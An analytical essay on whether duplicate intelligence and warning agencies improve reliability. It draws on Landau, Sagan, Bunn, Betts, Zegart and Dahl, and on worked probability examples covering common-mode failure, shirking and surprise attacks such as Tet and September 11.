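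If analysts go by their own clues whenever those clues exactly offset what they have heard, the group settles on the wrong answer about 16 percent of the time. Adding more analysts does not lower this error rate, because the later ones contribute no new information. If 21 analysts instead write down their conclusions before hearing anyone else's, their majority vote is wrong less than 3 percent of the time. The president would see near-unanimity in the first case and a split vote in the second, and would probably find the first more convincing.

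Merging agencies makes herding more likely, because analysts who share drafts, offices and promotion boards learn one another's conclusions early. Separate agencies can delay this, but they will herd too if they circulate their conclusions before everyone has made up their mind. Agencies therefore do well to pool raw evidence early, as centralizers want, but to share conclusions late. Posner points out in his newspaper article, however, that sharing evidence widely endangers secret sources.

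A decade later, Garicano himself provided an argument for the other side. Garicano and Rayo (2015), in *Why organizations fail*, blamed the FBI's decentralization for the failure before September 11. An FBI agent had to divide his time between solving his own cases and working with others to find broad patterns that might reveal a plot. Solving cases is easier to measure and reward, so agents came to favor it, and a decentralized bureau had no strong authority to redirect them. Garicano and Rayo offered such cases as "parables rather than as direct evidence of causal links", since anyone who studies failures can pick examples to fit a theory.

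The two papers can be reconciled. Agents who pursue their own cases are decentralized but do not duplicate each other's work. Nobody at the FBI was finding patterns well, and assigning two units to do so would have created redundancy in Landau's sense. The 2015 argument shows that someone with authority has to assign the shared task and reward people for doing it, but it does not settle whether to assign it to one team or two.

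### Evidence from laboratories, transit and city services

Most of the evidence for redundancy comes from settings very different from warning. In 1976, Dan Felsenthal and Eliezer Fuchs ran a laboratory experiment that evaluated five designs for a redundant organizational system. An experimenter can give each design the same task and count its errors against a known answer, which nobody can do with real intelligence agencies. But people must fail at the task fairly often in a short time, or there will be too few errors to count. A warning organization, by contrast, may wait thirty years for the event it is meant to warn of, and by then its staff may have stopped expecting it.

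More recent experiments on checking more closely resemble the work of warning. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people watched an automated system for failures, alone or in a redundant team. The team had an advantage when its members expected feedback on their individual performance, but without it, loafing could cancel the expected gain. *Redundant systems influences on performance* (1997) similarly found that redundancy in a routine error-checking task could either strengthen or obscure people's accountability. Neither experiment involved an enemy trying to deceive the monitors or a leader who did not want to hear from them.

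Jonathan Bendor's *Parallel Systems* (1985) is the best-known study of redundancy in real government. It examines public transport planning in the San Francisco Bay Area, Minneapolis–St. Paul and Washington. In Minneapolis–St. Paul, a transit commission wanted rail and a regional council preferred buses, so each had a reason to look for weaknesses in the other's plans. Bendor thought such rivalry could improve planning, and his cases show it among officials whose careers and budgets were at stake. But three cases are too few to separate the effect of rivalry from other differences between the regions. Transit planners also argue for years over proposals that everyone can read, whereas a warning body has to notice something that nobody has yet raised.

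Rowan Miranda and Allan Lerner (1995) addressed the charge of waste more directly, in a statistical study of American cities. Some cities deliver a service partly with their own employees and partly through contractors, which looks like duplication. Miranda and Lerner found that cities that did this tended to spend less, perhaps because each supplier gave the city a standard for judging the other. But the cities chose their own arrangements, and well-run cities may have been more likely to choose this one. A city also finds out within a week whether a contractor has collected the rubbish, while nobody can check a forecast of a once-in-a-century epidemic so quickly.

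These studies make it hard to maintain that duplication in government is always wasteful. They provide very little evidence about how much it reduces the chance of missing a rare catastrophe, and no plausible experiment could measure that directly. For such dangers, the case for redundancy rests mainly on the theory and on a few disasters that historians have studied closely.

### When a second unit is worth its price

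Landau answered the objection that duplication doubles the cost by arguing that reliability grows faster than expense, since by von Neumann's theorem it takes "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability". The table of independent units shows this pattern, with each added unit costing about the same as the one before and removing four fifths of the remaining misses. Acquisition Talk adds that making one project nearly perfect usually costs more than running two ordinary ones. This is plausible for analysis, where the mistakes left after a first careful check are often the hardest to find.

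But the same table shows the limit of the reply. The second unit catches 160 more dangers out of every 1,000, the third only 32 and the fourth about 6. Suppose a disaster has a 2 percent chance of happening in any year, and that a timely warning would prevent $10 billion of damage. The second unit then saves an average of $32 million a year and the third $6.4 million. If each unit costs $10 million a year to run, the second is worth adding but the third is not. If the warning would prevent ten times as much damage, four units would be justified, but not a fifth. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, similarly weighed the gains from further evaluation against its cost to work out the best size for several types of organization.

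Landau's reply also fails when the units share a blind spot, because adding more units then stops reducing misses. It suits satellites much less well than small teams of analysts, who can reuse evidence that someone has already paid to collect.

The case for duplicating analysts assumes that a government can hire a second team without harming the first. If experts are scarce, the real choice may be between one strong team and two weaker ones. Suppose the strong team misses 10 percent of dangers. Splitting it reduces misses only if each half, working independently, misses fewer than about 32 percent, because 0.32 × 0.32 is roughly 0.10. Halves that each miss 25 percent would together miss about 6 percent, but halves that each miss 40 percent would together miss 16 percent. The second result is quite possible for a subject that depends on a handful of specialists. The shortage of linguists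 and counterterrorism analysts that the 9/11 Commission complained about is therefore a stronger objection to duplication than its cost.

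## Why adding bodies can fail to add reliability

A government can count its experts before it sets up a second team, but some problems with redundancy appear only once the extra people are at work. After the September 11 attacks, experts urged Congress to post more guards at American nuclear sites, but the political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the sites less secure. A single fault can disable all the guards at once. Guards may also relax because they expect colleagues to do the job, and managers who feel well protected may take greater risks. The same problems can arise among people who read river gauges or intercepted messages.

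### One cause, several failures

Sagan used aircraft engines to illustrate common-mode failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly separate units fail together. A plane with four engines is less likely to lose all its thrust than a plane with two, but more likely to be destroyed by an exploding engine. Boeing argued on these grounds that its 777 was safer with two. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) made the same point with deliberately exaggerated odds. Suppose each engine fails on one flight in ten, one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane, and the plane can otherwise fly on a single engine. The chance of disaster is then about 2.8 percent with two engines and 3.9 percent with four.

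A guard who secretly works for the attackers is like the exploding engine, and each added guard is another chance of hiring one. In warning work, the equivalent could be a leak. Each additional agency that learns an informant's name could leak it, and a leak would deprive all the agencies of that source.

Other common-mode failures start outside the units. In 1982 a cloud of volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean, and the crew could restart them only after the plane had descended below the ash. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, thought that Sagan had overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy, and distinguished failures that spread between units from those with a common external cause. The distinction matters for deciding how many units to have, because adding units makes the spreading kind more likely but neither raises nor lowers the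 risk of the external kind.

For warning organizations, the equivalent of the ash cloud might be a forged document that every agency trusts or a theory of the enemy that every analyst learned at the same university. A small change to the formula for independent units lets us estimate how much such shared causes matter. Let *q* be each unit's chance of missing a real danger, and let *b* be the share of those misses that come from a cause common to all the units. A system of *n* units then misses a danger with a probability of about *bq* + ((1 − *b*)*q*)ⁿ. The first term is the chance that a shared cause makes every unit miss the danger, and the second is the chance that they all miss it for separate reasons. The table assumes that each unit misses one danger in five.

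| Units watching | All miss, if independent | All miss, if 30% of misses have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.0% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 6.0% |

If a shared cause accounts for 30 percent of misses, three units together miss nearly eight times as many dangers as three independent units would. Adding more units cannot bring the miss rate below 6 percent. Even if the shared cause accounted for only 10 percent of misses, three units would miss 2.6 percent of dangers, more than three times the rate for independent units.

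In the earlier example of the $10 billion disaster, a second independent unit saved $32 million a year. With the shared cause, it still saves about $24 million, well above its $10 million cost. If a warning would prevent ten times as much damage, four independent units would be worth their cost, but only three would be with the shared cause. Common causes are therefore a strong argument against having many similar agencies but a rather weak one against having two.

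But nobody knows *b*. Two units miss 4 percent of dangers together if they are independent and 8 percent if 30 percent of their misses have a shared cause. Telling these rates apart with reasonable confidence would take records of roughly two hundred real dangers, more than any famine office or missile-warning centre will ever have. Downer describes a similar problem in aviation. Engineers can test two parts together, but very reliable parts fail together too rarely for a laboratory to measure the rate.

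### Leaving the job to someone else

In August 2007 an American B-52 bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under its wings. The pilots thought the missiles were conventional. The plane sat on runways at the two bases for more than 24 hours without the special guards that nuclear weapons require. Nobody had double-checked because everyone assumed that someone else would, according to a review of Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* in The American Scholar. (The reviewer is evidently Sagan, since he claims the phrase "the problem of redundancy problem" as his own.)

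People may become less careful when they expect someone else to catch a danger, which Sagan called social shirking. A flood forecaster who sees a strange reading at two in the morning might drive out to inspect the gauge if nobody else is watching the river, but stay in bed if a second office is. Suppose one office working alone detects 80 percent of real dangers, but after the government adds a second, each detects only 50 percent. Even if their errors are independent, both miss 25 percent of dangers (0.5 × 0.5), so together they detect 75 percent. The public now pays for two offices that detect fewer dangers than one did alone. To do better than the original office, each would have to detect more than about 55 percent.

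Whether people would relax that much depends on what they gain by relaxing. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, modeled a team that watches a system for errors. If every member misses an error, the system crashes and all of them suffer the same penalty. Each member chooses how carefully to watch, and watching carefully takes effort. As the team grows, one member's care is less likely to decide whether the system crashes, so each member becomes more likely to miss an error.

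The team as a whole still becomes more reliable if the members have little to gain from relaxing further. Cheng's condition is that a 1 percent rise in a member's chance of missing an error reduces the extra effort needed to make a miss slightly less likely by more than 1 percent. Suppose it reduces that effort by 2 percent, and one watcher alone would miss 20 percent of errors. Two watchers will then each miss about 34 percent and together miss 12 percent, while three will each miss 45 percent and together miss 9 percent. If they had stayed as careful as the lone watcher, two would together have missed 4 percent and three 0.8 percent. If the reduction is exactly 1 percent, the second watcher adds no reliability.

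The members Cheng describes put in less effort because they share one penalty. A supervisor who can find out which member missed which error can reward them separately, much as individual feedback helped the teams in the monitoring experiments. But when events are rare, the supervisor has little evidence for judging each member.

A shared error is also easy to mistake for shirking. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman (2004) cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in reviews. Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to find the fault. He may be right, but a hundred diligent reviewers would also have missed it if they had all checked the work against the same mistaken drawing. The two failures look the same from outside, but making each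 reviewer personally accountable fixes only shirking.

### When the agencies have aims of their own

Cheng's watchers all want to prevent the crash, but real agencies may not want what the government wants. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) uses game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to study a political leader who decides how many agencies should handle a task. The agencies choose how hard to work or which policy to pursue, and their aims may conflict with the leader's.

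Ting found that redundancy can help a leader achieve her goals when the agencies' goals differ from hers. It helps less if even one agency has goals close to hers. In that case, several agencies may do worse than one, because each has a reason to let the others do the work. Suppose a president wants early notice of hunger, but the agriculture ministry is slow to report a failed harvest because it expects to be blamed. On Ting's reasoning, the president may gain by asking a second body to watch. If she already has a famine office that wants early warning as much as she does, adding more offices could give it a reason to do less.

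A much simpler game than Ting's shows how several willing agencies can fail where one would succeed. Suppose an agency values a timely warning at 10, whoever issues it, and the investigation needed to produce it costs 4. An agency on its own always investigates, because it comes out 6 ahead. Now suppose two such agencies decide at the same time, without knowing what the other will do. If they behave alike, each ends up investigating 60 percent of the time, because a 60 percent chance of getting 10 without investigating is worth the same as a certain 6. There is then a 16 percent chance that neither investigates. With three agencies, the chance that none investigates rises to about 25 percent.

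A leader can easily fix this particular failure by ordering one agency to investigate and letting the others add to its work if they wish. This is a good argument for having a lead agency, which doesn't require closing the others.

Ting also found that a leader may not need a second agency if she can take the task away from the first. Presumably the threat of losing the task keeps the first agency doing its work. That threat is likely to be much weaker in warning, where an office can neglect its work for years before the leader has any reason to notice.

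### Feeling safe and taking more risk

People may also take more risks when a safeguard protects them, which Sagan called overcompensation. In his account, managers who think their sites are secure become more willing to take on dangerous projects, which gives the guards more to protect. Downer sees similar overconfidence behind the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. NASA had long known that the shuttle's rubber O-ring seals were unreliable. But it remained confident in the design because each ring had a second ring behind it and no failure had ever breached both.

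A town overcompensates when it builds houses on a flood plain because two services now watch the river. A general overcompensates when he lets his troops go on leave because he assumes several agencies would notice an enemy mobilizing. But the added risk has to be large to cancel the benefit. If a second flood service cuts the share of floods missed from 20 to 8 percent, the town is worse off only if it puts more than two and a half times as much property on the flood plain. A single office with an excellent reputation can inspire the same confidence, so this part of Sagan's argument applies to any warning system that people trust.

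### A simulated guard force

In *How a System Backfires*, Navid Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's three ideas in a computer simulation, which he presented in 2007 and published in a journal in 2008. The simulated managers compare the security they perceive with the security they want, and hire guards to close the gap. They start with 8 fully effective guards but need 10. They take about six months to perceive a change in security and three months to hire. With no other effects in the model, hiring closes the gap.

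He then added infiltration, his version of common-mode failure. The managers can supervise only about ten guards properly, so infiltrators get in more easily as the force grows, and they make the attackers stronger. Security rises at first but falls before reaching the target. The managers respond by hiring more guards, which makes the infiltration worse.

Shirking alone did not make security collapse in the simulation. Each guard works at 70 percent of full effectiveness once the force is 20 percent larger than needed, and at 55 percent once it is twice the size needed. Ten diligent guards would be enough, but the managers notice improvements late and keep hiring, and the newcomers make everyone less diligent. Under Ghaffarzadegan's published equations, the force settles at about seventeen guards doing the work of ten, so the site is as secure as the managers wanted but at a much higher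 cost. But when he combined shirking with infiltration, security fell further than with infiltration alone.

Overcompensation did not reduce security by itself either. Managers opened more risky facilities whenever they felt safe, then hired more guards to protect them. Over a longer period, this repeatedly returned the guard force to a size at which infiltration could do serious damage, even when the attackers started out weak.

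The simulation supported Sagan fully on common-mode failure, partly on shirking, and only indirectly on overcompensation. It is weak evidence about real guards because Ghaffarzadegan chose the strength of each effect himself. In particular, he held the managers' ability to supervise constant while the force grew. When he let that ability grow too, security recovered, and he recommended expanding supervision along with the force. A government that adds warning agencies could likewise spend some of the money on people who check where each agency's evidence comes from.

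### Bunn's reply

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Matthew Bunn (2004), a specialist in nuclear security, accepted that guards affect one another's performance and added reasons why a larger force might do worse. To enlarge a force, managers may make tired guards work longer hours or hire so quickly that they skimp on training and background checks. But Bunn replied that such arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful analysis. Sagan had acknowledged that they do not prove that additional guards are useless.

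Sagan illustrated shirking with a guard who is 75 percent effective alone, and supposed that each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. An article about his paper, Institutional Investor's *fail safe operations failing to be safe*, presents the same figures as research findings on how often witnesses to a crime call the police. Bunn treated them as assumptions, noting that no public data existed on how strongly the size of a guard force affects its members, and then varied them. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds if each additional guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 points, as in Sagan's version, or multiplies it by 0.85 or 0.95.

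| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

All three versions include shirking, but the best number of guards differs widely among them. Bunn thought the subtracting version the least plausible, since experienced people around the world protect sites with far more than six guards. It is hard to believe that adding a sixth guard would make the whole force useless, as that version implies. Even in that version, two guards do better than one.

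Bunn also gave reasons why guards might become more effective as their number grows. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a stronger force might persuade them to stay and fight. A larger force can also require two people for critical tasks, which makes an infiltrator less dangerous. One traitor would be a disaster for a force of five guards facing three attackers but should make little difference in a force of twenty. A warning analyst may similarly find it easier to defend an unwelcome forecast when another agency has reached it separately.

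Bunn wanted to use evidence to decide how large the guard force should be. He proposed measuring how guards perform in forces of different sizes during the mock attacks that American nuclear facilities already hold, in which both sides use harmless weapons resembling laser-tag equipment. He wanted people outside the guard force to design these exercises, because guards are unlikely to take the idea of their own shirking seriously. But guards know when an exercise is happening and are unlikely to shirk while being watched.

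A government could test its warning agencies by giving them unlabelled data from past disasters, or by adding artificial signals to their ordinary data without telling the analysts which ones are false. Unannounced tests would reveal some shirking and some shared blind spots, but not a blind spot that the test designers share with the analysts.

### Making units less alike

If 30 percent of each unit's misses come from a shared cause, three units together miss 6.3 percent of dangers. Adding a fourth similar unit lowers this only to 6.0 percent, whereas reducing the shared portion to 20 percent lowers it to 4.4 percent. Once a government has two or three warning bodies, it will usually gain more by making them less alike than by adding another.

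Different sources of evidence probably help most. Aircraft can measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite, so an error in one measurement shows up as a disagreement with the others. A health ministry could ask one team to track hospital admissions and another to track virus traces in sewage. But if both teams send their samples to the same laboratory, one contaminated machine could mislead them both.

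The units can also work by different methods. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, distinguish identical units that do the same task from units that do it in different ways, such as the bombers, submarines and land-based missiles that carry American nuclear weapons. Downer points out that even when teams work apart, designers with the same professional background and similar instructions tend to produce similar designs. A central authority can sometimes get more variety by ordering the teams to use different approaches, and a director with two warning teams could do the same. In the software experiments that Downer reviews, varied designs were safer than identical copies but less safe than fully independent ones would have been.

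Separate funding matters because of the conflicting aims that Ting studied. Two agencies whose budgets depend on the same minister have the same reason to avoid warnings that would embarrass the minister, however different their instruments are. Funding one of them from another source removes that shared reason, though the new funder may also find some warnings embarrassing.

Units that are otherwise separate can fail together if they share staff. All three engines of a Lockheed airliner once failed because the same maintenance crew had refitted the oil lines on each without the seals that prevent leaks. Airlines that fly twin-engine planes across wide oceans must now have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine. Warning agencies likewise have reason to recruit from different professions and to be careful about moving people between agencies. The postings outside their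 own service that Lederman praised teach officers to understand one another, but they can also spread one set of assumptions through every office.

Even units with nothing in common would miss some of the same dangers, because some dangers are hard for anyone to see. Suppose half of all dangers are easy, so that each unit misses 5 percent of them, and half are hard, so that each misses 35 percent. Each unit then misses 20 percent overall. Two separate units will both miss about 6.3 percent of dangers, rather than the 4 percent expected if all dangers were equally hard to see, because most of each unit's misses are among the hard ones.

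Independence is also hard to write into a rule. American and European aviation regulators had identically worded rules on keeping redundant wiring apart, but the Europeans read theirs more strictly, and Boeing had to redesign the wiring of its 747-400 late in the approval process. A law that only calls two warning bodies "independent" would be open to the same dispute. A more useful law would list what the two may not share, beginning with their sources and the official who sets their budgets.

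## The case that some warning failures are inevitable

Even if a government followed all of this advice and set up two warning bodies with different sources, professions and funders, Richard Betts would still expect it to be caught by surprise eventually. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argued that no reorganization could prevent intelligence failures, because the worst ones have less to do with missing information than with how leaders think about the information they receive. He was writing after the Vietnam War and a Senate inquiry into the American intelligence agencies, when there were many plans to reorganize them.

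### From ambiguous evidence to ignored warnings

He begins by arguing that analysts usually have signs of a surprise attack beforehand, but that the signs also fit other explanations. In January 1968, during Tet, the lunar new year, nearly 70,000 communist soldiers attacked more than a hundred cities and towns in South Vietnam. Kitchens, in *Crisis and Intelligence*, a study based on his 1984 talk, found that American intelligence had picked up preparations for coordinated attacks on an unusual scale and had even mentioned many of the eventual targets. But nine days before the attacks, the communists had begun a siege at Khe Sanh, in the far north, and the military read it as the start of a campaign to seize the northern provinces. Collecting more reports might not have helped, since the analysts already had more than they could sort.

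An analyst with evidence like this can honestly say only that an attack is possible. Trujillo (2012) explains in *Are Intelligence Failures Inevitable?* that Betts thought such ambivalence dangerous because a hedged estimate gives leaders little new information and leaves them free to find support in it for whatever they already meant to do. Kitchens adds that agencies preparing a joint estimate tend to settle their differences with wording vague enough for all to accept.

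Reforms that might improve warning tend to decay. After a disaster, a government adds reviews, training and new channels for dissent, all of which take time and money. In the quiet years that follow, leaders see no benefit from these measures, so people stop bothering with them. According to a National Academies volume on intelligence analysis, social science has no ready-made instructions for making improvements last.

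Betts put most weight on how leaders use finished analysis. Leaders often dismiss a correct estimate because it contradicts what they believe or have already decided. In the late 1970s, American policy toward Iran rested on the assumption that the Shah would stay in power. According to Kitchens, policymakers therefore did not ask whether he would, and analysts had no incentive to raise the question. Leaders can also choose among estimates. The CIA was often sceptical about the bombing campaigns in Southeast Asia but occasionally wrote a more hopeful paper. Betts notes that McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, brought one of these directly to the president's attention in 1965.

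Betts thinks analysis and decision influence each other too much to be separated, so he counts a dismissed warning as an intelligence failure even when the warning organization has missed nothing. His claim that intelligence failures are inevitable therefore covers the whole warning chain.

### Six remedies and their side effects

Betts examined six common remedies and thought that each either required more time than leaders have or created a new problem while solving an old one.

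Worst-case analysis, which treats every ambiguous sign as a real threat, is expensive, and leaders who hear that everything is urgent stop listening. The Israeli command thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October, when Egypt and Syria did attack. No attack came in May, and according to a footnote in Betts's article, the chief of staff, David Elazar, complained afterwards that he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. He failed to persuade his colleagues when he was right. Even a correct warning can damage its author's credibility if the enemy sees the defenders preparing and calls off the attack.

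Under multiple advocacy, a leader hears several advisers argue for different views. The political scientist Alexander George, who proposed it, required that there be "no major maldistribution" of power, information or bargaining skill among the advisers. Betts doubted that anyone could equalize influence or skill by design. He added that doing so would strengthen mistaken arguments as much as sound ones, and that a president with no expertise in the subject would still have to choose between experts. A leader served by redundant agencies faces the same difficulty whenever two of them disagree.

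A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view because he was assigned to. His colleagues know this and can discount what he says, and they may then start to treat sincere dissenters as if they were also playing a part. Conversely, a weak argument can gain respectability because somebody had to make it.

Betts accepted that incentives for analysts had been poor. Military promotion rules had long penalized intelligence officers, so capable officers avoided the work. Better incentives are hard to design, however. Analysts will hedge more if they are punished for wrong forecasts. Rewarding bold forecasts will mostly promote lucky analysts, because attacks are too rare to show who has good judgment.

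The last remedy Betts lists, apart from consolidation, is to train people to recognize their own preconceptions. Policymakers probably need this training more than analysts do, but they have the least time for it. Betts recalled that, as a junior member of the National Security Council staff, he never had time to read all the analyses relevant to his work.

Betts's ideal was a director of central intelligence who was both a scholar and a skilled politician. According to Trujillo, this director would argue for unusual analyses and explain to the president why the agencies disagreed. The president would have to like and trust the director and be willing to sit through long briefings, so Betts did not expect to see such a director often. Although he was sceptical of organizational remedies, Betts imagined a single head whose job was to convey disagreement to the president, which is one way to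 combine centralization with redundancy.

### Consolidation, redundancy and fusion centres

After a failure, reformers usually want to merge or streamline agencies. Betts replied that rivalry and bureaucracy tend to return, and that cutting or combining staff creates new weaknesses. The history of American military intelligence supports him. A restructuring in 1961 created the Defense Intelligence Agency, yet more than thirty years later Travers, who worked there, was still asking for a merger of the military's separate producers of national intelligence.

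Betts defended redundancy, but with reservations. His book *Enemies of Intelligence* (2007) sorts the causes of failure into three groups. "Outside enemies" are foreign adversaries who hide their plans. "Innocent enemies" are organizational faults, such as negligence, gaps in coverage and missing skills. "Inherent enemies" are the limits of human perception and memory, along with the trade-offs built into intelligence work. Dujmovic's (2007) review of the book in the CIA's journal lists inefficiency caused by redundant organizations among the innocent enemies.

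In 2005 an official commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction recommended more centres to achieve "fusion", in which analysts from different agencies work on a subject together. But Betts thought the centres would reduce competitive analysis, create new "stovepipes" (channels that carry information upward but not across to other offices), and become large bureaucracies that would be hard to close.

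A fusion centre removes less competition if the agencies that lend it analysts can keep enough good ones to disagree with it. The risk of new stovepipes is greatest for threats that span two subjects. For example, a plot to steal nuclear material could fall between a terrorism centre and a weapons centre, as plots used to fall between the CIA and the FBI.

Betts thought that intelligence needed both centralization and decentralization, but that this "does not mean that it is possible" to exploit both (quoted in a review from the Federation of American Scientists). He is right that a president cannot demand several independent opinions and a single agreed text at the same time. But the conflict is less severe if one director pools the evidence and separate teams judge it.

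Reforms can also undo one another. According to the same review, after the case of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, overseers wanted to restrict who could read reports about secret operations. About a decade later, after September 11, the main recommendation was to share information more widely. Each reform was a reasonable response to the latest failure but made the other kind of failure more likely. Betts therefore preferred small changes to sweeping ones.

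### Planning for surprise

Michael Handel, a scholar of strategy, came to a similarly pessimistic view by studying the 1973 war that surprised Israel. He concluded in *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise* (1977) that more information does not necessarily make surprise less likely.

One of Michael Handel's explanations is what the political scientist James Wirtz calls the risk paradox. A plan can look so reckless that the defender doesn't take it seriously or prepare for it, which makes the plan much less reckless. In Military Strategy Magazine's *Michael Handel October 7 and the Theory of Surprise*, Wirtz applied this to the Hamas attack on Israel in 2023. Israeli officials correctly judged that Hamas could not defeat an alert army, but their confidence in that judgment was part of the reason the army was not alert. A second agency that asked the same question would have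 reached the same answer. To be useful, it would have had to ask what Hamas could do if nobody was ready.

Handel advised armies to plan as if there would be no warning at all. He thought a vulnerable state like Israel should mobilize when in doubt, even at great cost, while taking care that repeated mobilizations did not make people careless. He also wanted governments to set up several intelligence agencies, protect differences of opinion inside each, and share information more freely among ranks. So although he put the inevitability of surprise in his title, he still believed some structures were better than others.

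### What "inevitable" can mean

People who call warning failures inevitable may mean that every warning system will eventually fail, that a particular disaster could not have been avoided, or that how warning is organized makes no difference. These claims are easy to confuse, but the evidence for the first is much better than the evidence for the other two.

If a warning system has a fixed chance *p* of missing a disaster each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one miss in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

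| Period | At least one miss, if the yearly chance is 2% | At least one miss, if the yearly chance is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 18% | 10% |
| 50 years | 64% | 39% |
| 100 years | 87% | 63% |
| 200 years | 98% | 87% |

Betts is right in the sense that both systems will almost certainly fail given enough time. But the better one is far more likely to go fifty years without a miss, and its first miss comes after a hundred years on average instead of fifty. That difference matters to the people living under the worse system, even if failure is eventually inevitable under both.

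Redundancy can produce an improvement of this size even when it works badly. If a danger arises one year in ten and a single office misses one danger in five, the chance of a miss in any year is 2 percent. In the earlier example, adding a second office that shared 30 percent of its misses with the first lowered the miss rate from 20 to 8 percent. That reduces the yearly chance of a miss to 0.8 percent and the chance of at least one miss in fifty years to about 33 percent.

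Betts accepted that structure could make some difference. In a sentence that Trujillo quotes, he wrote that marginal reforms "may reduce the probability of error" even though some failures would remain. Kitchens was more skeptical. He accepted that some procedural changes would help, but called it illusory to believe that reorganization would "at least lessen the chance of surprises".

His own account of Iran suggests otherwise. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought the Shah's power rested on his army and security services. The State Department's intelligence bureau gave more weight to popular support and economic discontent, and asked how unhappy Iranians were, which turned out to be the more useful question. The agencies tried to write a joint estimate but could not resolve their differences and never finished it. If they had been free to submit separate estimates, the State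 Department's question could have reached the president, although he might still have ignored it.

A more careful sceptic would say that structure makes only a small difference because leaders cause most of the failures. Suppose the yearly risk of a disaster is 2 percent, with a quarter of that risk due to warning organizations and the rest to leaders who dismiss good warnings. A flawless organization would then reduce the chance of a disaster within fifty years only from 64 to 53 percent.

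Decay weakens the case for reform in the same way. If a reform halves the yearly risk of failure from 2 to 1 percent but loses a tenth of its remaining effect every year, the chance of a failure within fifty years falls only to about 60 percent, compared with 39 percent if the reform had lasted. On these figures, a government would do better to maintain an old reform than to design a new one, although maintenance is duller work and earns less credit.

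Nobody knows what share of failures leaders cause, and the warning system's structure affects that share. A president may find it harder to ignore three agencies than one, or may listen only to a single trusted adviser. Betts gives strong reasons to expect modest gains from reorganization, but he can't show that the gains are too small to be worth having.

### Lost chances before September 11

In *Spying Blind*, the political scientist Amy Zegart (2007) quotes Betts's remark that even the best intelligence systems will have big failures, and replies that the American agencies were nowhere close to being the best. She blames their failure to adapt after the Cold War on their cultures, their promotion incentives and a structure that kept them from working together.

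Her best example concerns Khalid al-Mihdhar, a future hijacker. In January 2000 the CIA watched him attend an al-Qaeda meeting in Malaysia. It learned his full name and passport number and found that he held a multiple-entry U.S. visa. It did not put him on the State Department's watch list until 23 August 2001, nineteen days before the attacks. By then he had been in the country for months and had obtained a California identification card in his own name.

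This evidence was not very ambiguous, and no president had dismissed it. The CIA was not in the habit of putting al-Qaeda members on the watch list and gave no formal training in how to do so. One employee told investigators he believed that listing them was "not incumbent" even on the agency's special bin Laden unit. Zegart counted 11 missed opportunities at the CIA and 12 at the FBI.

She nevertheless wrote that nobody would ever know whether the attacks could have been prevented. That is the right conclusion about a single event, but the missed opportunities still matter. Suppose each of the 23 had a 3 percent chance of exposing the plot. If those chances were independent, acting on all 23 opportunities would have had about a 50 percent chance of exposing it. They were not independent, since several concerned the same few men, so the true figure could be quite different. But the example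 shows how faults that each look minor afterwards can together make a large difference.

Trujillo applied Betts's theory to the same attacks and blamed policy. Presidents Clinton and Bush both knew bin Laden was a threat, and on 6 August 2001 Bush received a briefing that bin Laden was determined to attack inside the United States. Bush's cabinet did not meet to consider a draft of a new policy toward al-Qaeda until 4 September.

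In Zegart's very different reading, the August briefing gave the impression that the FBI had the threat covered, and it left out al-Mihdhar's visa, the meeting in Malaysia and the Phoenix memo about flight schools. Her account is more convincing on this point, because a leader who receives a general alarm without specific facts to guide his response has not really had the chance to dismiss a correct warning. Still, Trujillo is right that the president did not need those facts to order a nationwide alert like the one the government had used before the millennium celebrations.

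Zegart also found that a dozen unclassified studies between 1991 and 2001 had made 340 recommendations for the intelligence agencies. The agencies had fully carried out only 35 of them before the attacks, and 268 had led to no action. She meant this as evidence that the problems were known and could have been fixed. Betts could use the same count to argue that organizational faults are almost as hard to change as human nature.

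Her evidence is less clear about how many warning bodies there should be. Responsibility for counterterrorism was split among 46 agencies with no central strategy or budget, which supports the case for centralization. But the delay in reporting al-Mihdhar occurred inside the CIA, and merging it with other agencies would not by itself have taught anyone there to use the watch list. An essay from the Hoover Institution similarly finds organizational faults behind the American failure to foresee the Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, an episode people usually remember as an intelligence success.

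### Attacks that failed

Zegart, like most investigators of disasters, said little about occasions when warning worked. Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) compared successful surprise attacks with attacks that the intended victims foiled.

One of Dahl's comparisons is between Pearl Harbor and the Battle of Midway, six months later. Before Midway, American naval codebreakers worked out where the Japanese fleet was going and roughly when it would arrive. Admiral Chester Nimitz believed them and had his carriers waiting. Dahl concluded that prevention required both precise, tactical intelligence and leaders receptive to it. General warnings that an enemy was dangerous were fairly common and did little good.

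If he is right, leaders are less stubborn when a warning specifies who will attack, where and when, and a warning organization can help make warnings more specific. Betts may have held a similar view. According to Dujmovic, Betts thought the main intelligence failure before September 11 was "insufficient collection of unambiguous information".

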